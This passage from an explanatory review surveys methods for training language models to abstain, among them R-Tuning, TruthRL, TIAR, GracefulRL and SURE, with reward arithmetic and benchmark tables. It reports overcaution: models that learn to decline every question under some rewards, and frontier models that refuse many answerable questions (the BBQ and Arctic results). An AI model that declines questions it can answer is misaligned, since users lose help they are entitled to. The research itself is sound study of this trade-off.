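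In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested three frontier models on puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out an unfamiliar language from translated examples. They deleted the example whose loss affected the most questions. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, this removed the only occurrence of *hoti* ("is"). They told the models to abstain if the examples were insufficient, but the models rarely did and often still answered correctly. These answers show that the instruction did not restrict the models to the supplied text. They are not clear evidence of guessing, because the models may have remembered the published puzzles or inferred the missing word from its parts.

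The newest models also differ greatly in how readily they decline. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points).

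The findings about size and reasoning therefore still hold where researchers have tested them, but leading models no longer all abstain too little. Some decline often, but whether they decline depends only weakly on whether an answer is available.

### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

R-Tuning is an early method of training a model to abstain. Pan and colleagues describe the procedure and used it as a baseline:

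1. Sample many answers to each training question.
2. If none is right, replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".
3. Fine-tune the model on the relabelled data.

The rule changes a question's label only if all 256 sampled answers are wrong, which makes it very lenient towards guessing. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, the chance that all 256 samples are wrong is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%. The question therefore keeps its original label 92% of the time, and the model learns to answer a question it almost always gets wrong.

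The labels also depend on the model that produced them, so fixed labels can become outdated as training changes the model.

Pan and colleagues trained their model only on W questions. Every question had a known answer, and the target was "I don't know" because the model lacked that answer. Separate tests are needed to show whether a model trained this way also declines U questions, which have no answer.

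### Separate rewards for right, wrong and declined answers

Reinforcement learning needs no fixed labels. GRPO, a widely used version, samples a group of replies to the same question and gives each a reward. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

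Ordinary training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so an abstention earns the same reward as a wrong answer. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Reply | Ordinary reward | Result after GRPO | TruthRL reward | Result after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
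| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The ordinary reward discourages abstentions as strongly as wrong answers. TruthRL's reward encourages abstention in this example because wrong answers outnumber right ones. If six replies had been right and one wrong, the average reward would have been above zero, and training would have discouraged the abstention. Answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the model has a 50% chance of being right, as on a benchmark that subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

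Later methods make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. Zhang and colleagues, whose search model learned to abstain more on questions it usually got wrong, first estimated the model's chance *p* of answering each question correctly. They set the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − *p* and adjusted it if the model was declining too much or too little overall. If *p* is 0.2, abstaining earns 0.8 before any adjustment, and an attempt earns 0.2 on average.

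Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, estimates *p* from the group of replies, as the share of attempts that were right. It starts with TruthRL's rewards and adds 1 − 2*p* to the result for each abstention. In the example, two of six attempts were right, so the result for an abstention rises from 0.30 to 0.63.

Several versions of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on 656 factual questions and tested on AbstentionBench. The table includes DPO, a form of preference training that here favoured "I don't know" over wrong answers. The table's first row shows the model before this training and comes from the Inspect Evals run, which used a smaller sample.

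| Training | Recall, missing facts in maths | Recall, false premises | Accuracy, maths | Accuracy, false-premise dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 50.0% | – | – |
| R-Tuning | 60.7% | 45.6% | 86.2% | 44.2% |
| DPO | 61.1% | 47.0% | 89.7% | 46.7% |
| TruthRL | 65.5% | 46.7% | 90.3% | 50.5% |
| TIAR | 63.8% | 46.7% | 91.7% | 48.4% |

TruthRL had higher recall and accuracy than R-Tuning on both datasets. The evidence for TIAR's extra adjustment is weak because its abstention F1 was higher than TruthRL's on only 17 of the benchmark's 31 subsets, and each method was trained only once.

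The starting model mattered much more than the choice among these four methods. With Qwen3-8B, all four reached 88% to 90% recall on false premises, about twice their recall with Llama.

### When the model learns to decline everything

An abstention always earns the same reward, while an attempt at a difficult question usually earns less. A model can therefore learn to decline every question before it learns to answer the ones it is capable of answering. Once all the sampled replies to a question are abstentions, their rewards all equal the group average, so GRPO no longer reinforces any of them. *KARL* (2026) reports this collapse with TruthRL's rewards, whereas abstention disappeared under ordinary rewards.

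*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) showed that the size of the reward for "I don't know" affects how often a model declines to answer. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, Granite 3.3 2B never declined when the reward was −0.5, declined 7% of questions at −0.25, and declined every question at 0.3. A reward of 0.3 worked better for Qwen3 4B, which declined 41.0% of questions while its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

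Those figures imply that Qwen answered 48.7% of the questions correctly. If it had abstained on almost none before, its right answers must have fallen from about 67%, so it lost nearly as many right answers as wrong ones.

The opposite failure occurred on open-ended questions. The models so rarely answered "I don't know" that reinforcement learning had almost no examples to reward, and training did not reduce hallucinations.

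In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why training gets stuck. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value *c* in between for abstaining. When a model produces one kind of outcome almost every time, ordinary reinforcement learning changes it only slightly. In a maze task, a small neural network could aim for the goal or retreat to a safe square. Training with any value of *c* they tried from 0.3 upwards led it to retreat every time.

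Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) × ln (chance of a right answer) + c × ln (1 − chance of a wrong answer)

Suppose *c* is 0.4 and a model declines a question 98% of the time, answers it correctly 1% of the time, and answers it incorrectly 1% of the time. If correct answers rise to 2% and abstentions fall to 97%, the average reward rises by only 0.006, while the new objective rises by 0.42. Training on the new objective therefore pushes the model much more strongly toward the correct answer.

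The logarithm also has a drawback. If the model's attempts at a question succeed less often than *c*, the formula is highest when the model still gives a wrong answer with probability 1 − *c*, or 20% when *c* is 0.8. When none of the sampled replies is right, the training algorithm rewards only the avoidance of errors, which partly prevents this.

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on maths problems using five values of *c*, each with its own prompt instruction. They told the model always to attempt an answer when *c* was 0, and to "be quite careful and avoid guessing" when it was 0.8. One model thus learned several levels of caution, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend for benchmarks that state their penalties.

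On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the boldest setting attempted nearly every problem, right answers fell from about 21% to 18%, and risk fell from 79% to 33%. This trade-off is much better than the one in the medical test, but every AIME problem has an answer, so the result concerns only W errors.

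Another way to avoid collapse is to train a model to answer every question and state its confidence, then have the system abstain when that confidence falls below a threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) favours a method of this kind, which rewards correctness and, to a lesser degree, accurate confidence. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, however, GracefulRL gave more correct answers at a lower error rate than a model trained to state its confidence.

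### How often models decline answerable questions

Even without collapse, training can make a model decline questions it should answer. Pan and colleagues' results on BBQ, a dataset about stereotypes, include a measure of this. In one BBQ question, a counsellor advises Betty and James, and the model has to say who wants to study science or engineering. The model should abstain when it has no more information, but other versions of such questions supply the answer.

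The published percentages fit a test of 51 unanswerable and 49 answerable questions, which makes it possible to work out both kinds of error.

| Model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 51 (0%) | 14 of 49 (29%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 51 (16%) | 6 of 49 (12%) |
| Gemini 3 | 2 of 51 (4%) | 1 of 49 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TIAR | 2 of 51 (4%) | 12 of 49 (24%) |

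Claude has the highest recall, and the small trained model ties with Gemini. Gemini is clearly the best of the four when unnecessary abstentions also count, so high recall on these questions doesn't require over-declining.

The Arctic questions are harder to interpret. ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time when the right answer was among the options. That rate is very high, but the model may not have recognised the right answer, so some of those abstentions may have prevented wrong answers. A researcher could test this by making the model choose an option each time and counting how many choices were right.

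Training on both answerable and unanswerable questions can limit the cost. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* fine-tuned four reasoning models on a mixture that was about 60% unanswerable. Its reward, called SURE, is

0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (share of the reasoning after the model first notes missing information)

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model writes 40 sentences, notes the gap in the tenth and finally abstains. Three-quarters of its reasoning comes after that point, so it earns 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, it earns about 0.92.

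SURE raised recall on unanswerable questions by an average of 17.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 3 points. Rewarding correctness alone also improved recall and lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so SURE's main advantage was 44% shorter reasoning. If 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, SURE would produce about 18 more justified abstentions and 27 fewer right answers. The trade-off is better if users often leave out necessary details.

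### Does learned abstention carry over?

The SURE tests used new questions from the same benchmarks that supplied the training data, so they don't show whether the models would abstain on other kinds of question. Arora and colleagues provide a stronger test because they trained their model on maths and tested it on AbstentionBench, which covers subjects such as history, medicine and moral dilemmas. The model's average F1 for abstention rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as the prompt's level of caution increased from *c* = 0.2 to *c* = 0.8. An instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590.

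The model clearly responded to the instruction outside maths, but these scores are poor evidence that it could identify unanswerable questions. If half of a dataset is unanswerable, as in SQuAD 2.0, a program that always declines gets an F1 of about 0.667. The share varies between datasets, so this isn't an exact baseline for the average, but a model could still improve its F1 considerably just by declining more often. To tell how much of the gain reflects better judgement, we would need to know how often the model declined answerable questions.

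Pan and colleagues trained only on questions that had answers. On Llama, the four methods raised recall for maths problems with missing facts by about 4 to 9 points over the Inspect Evals run, but recall on false premises was 3 to 4 points lower. Small changes are unreliable because the samples differ, but there is no sign of improvement on false premises. A model can learn to decline when its attempts usually fail, yet still answer a false-premise question that it can answer fluently.
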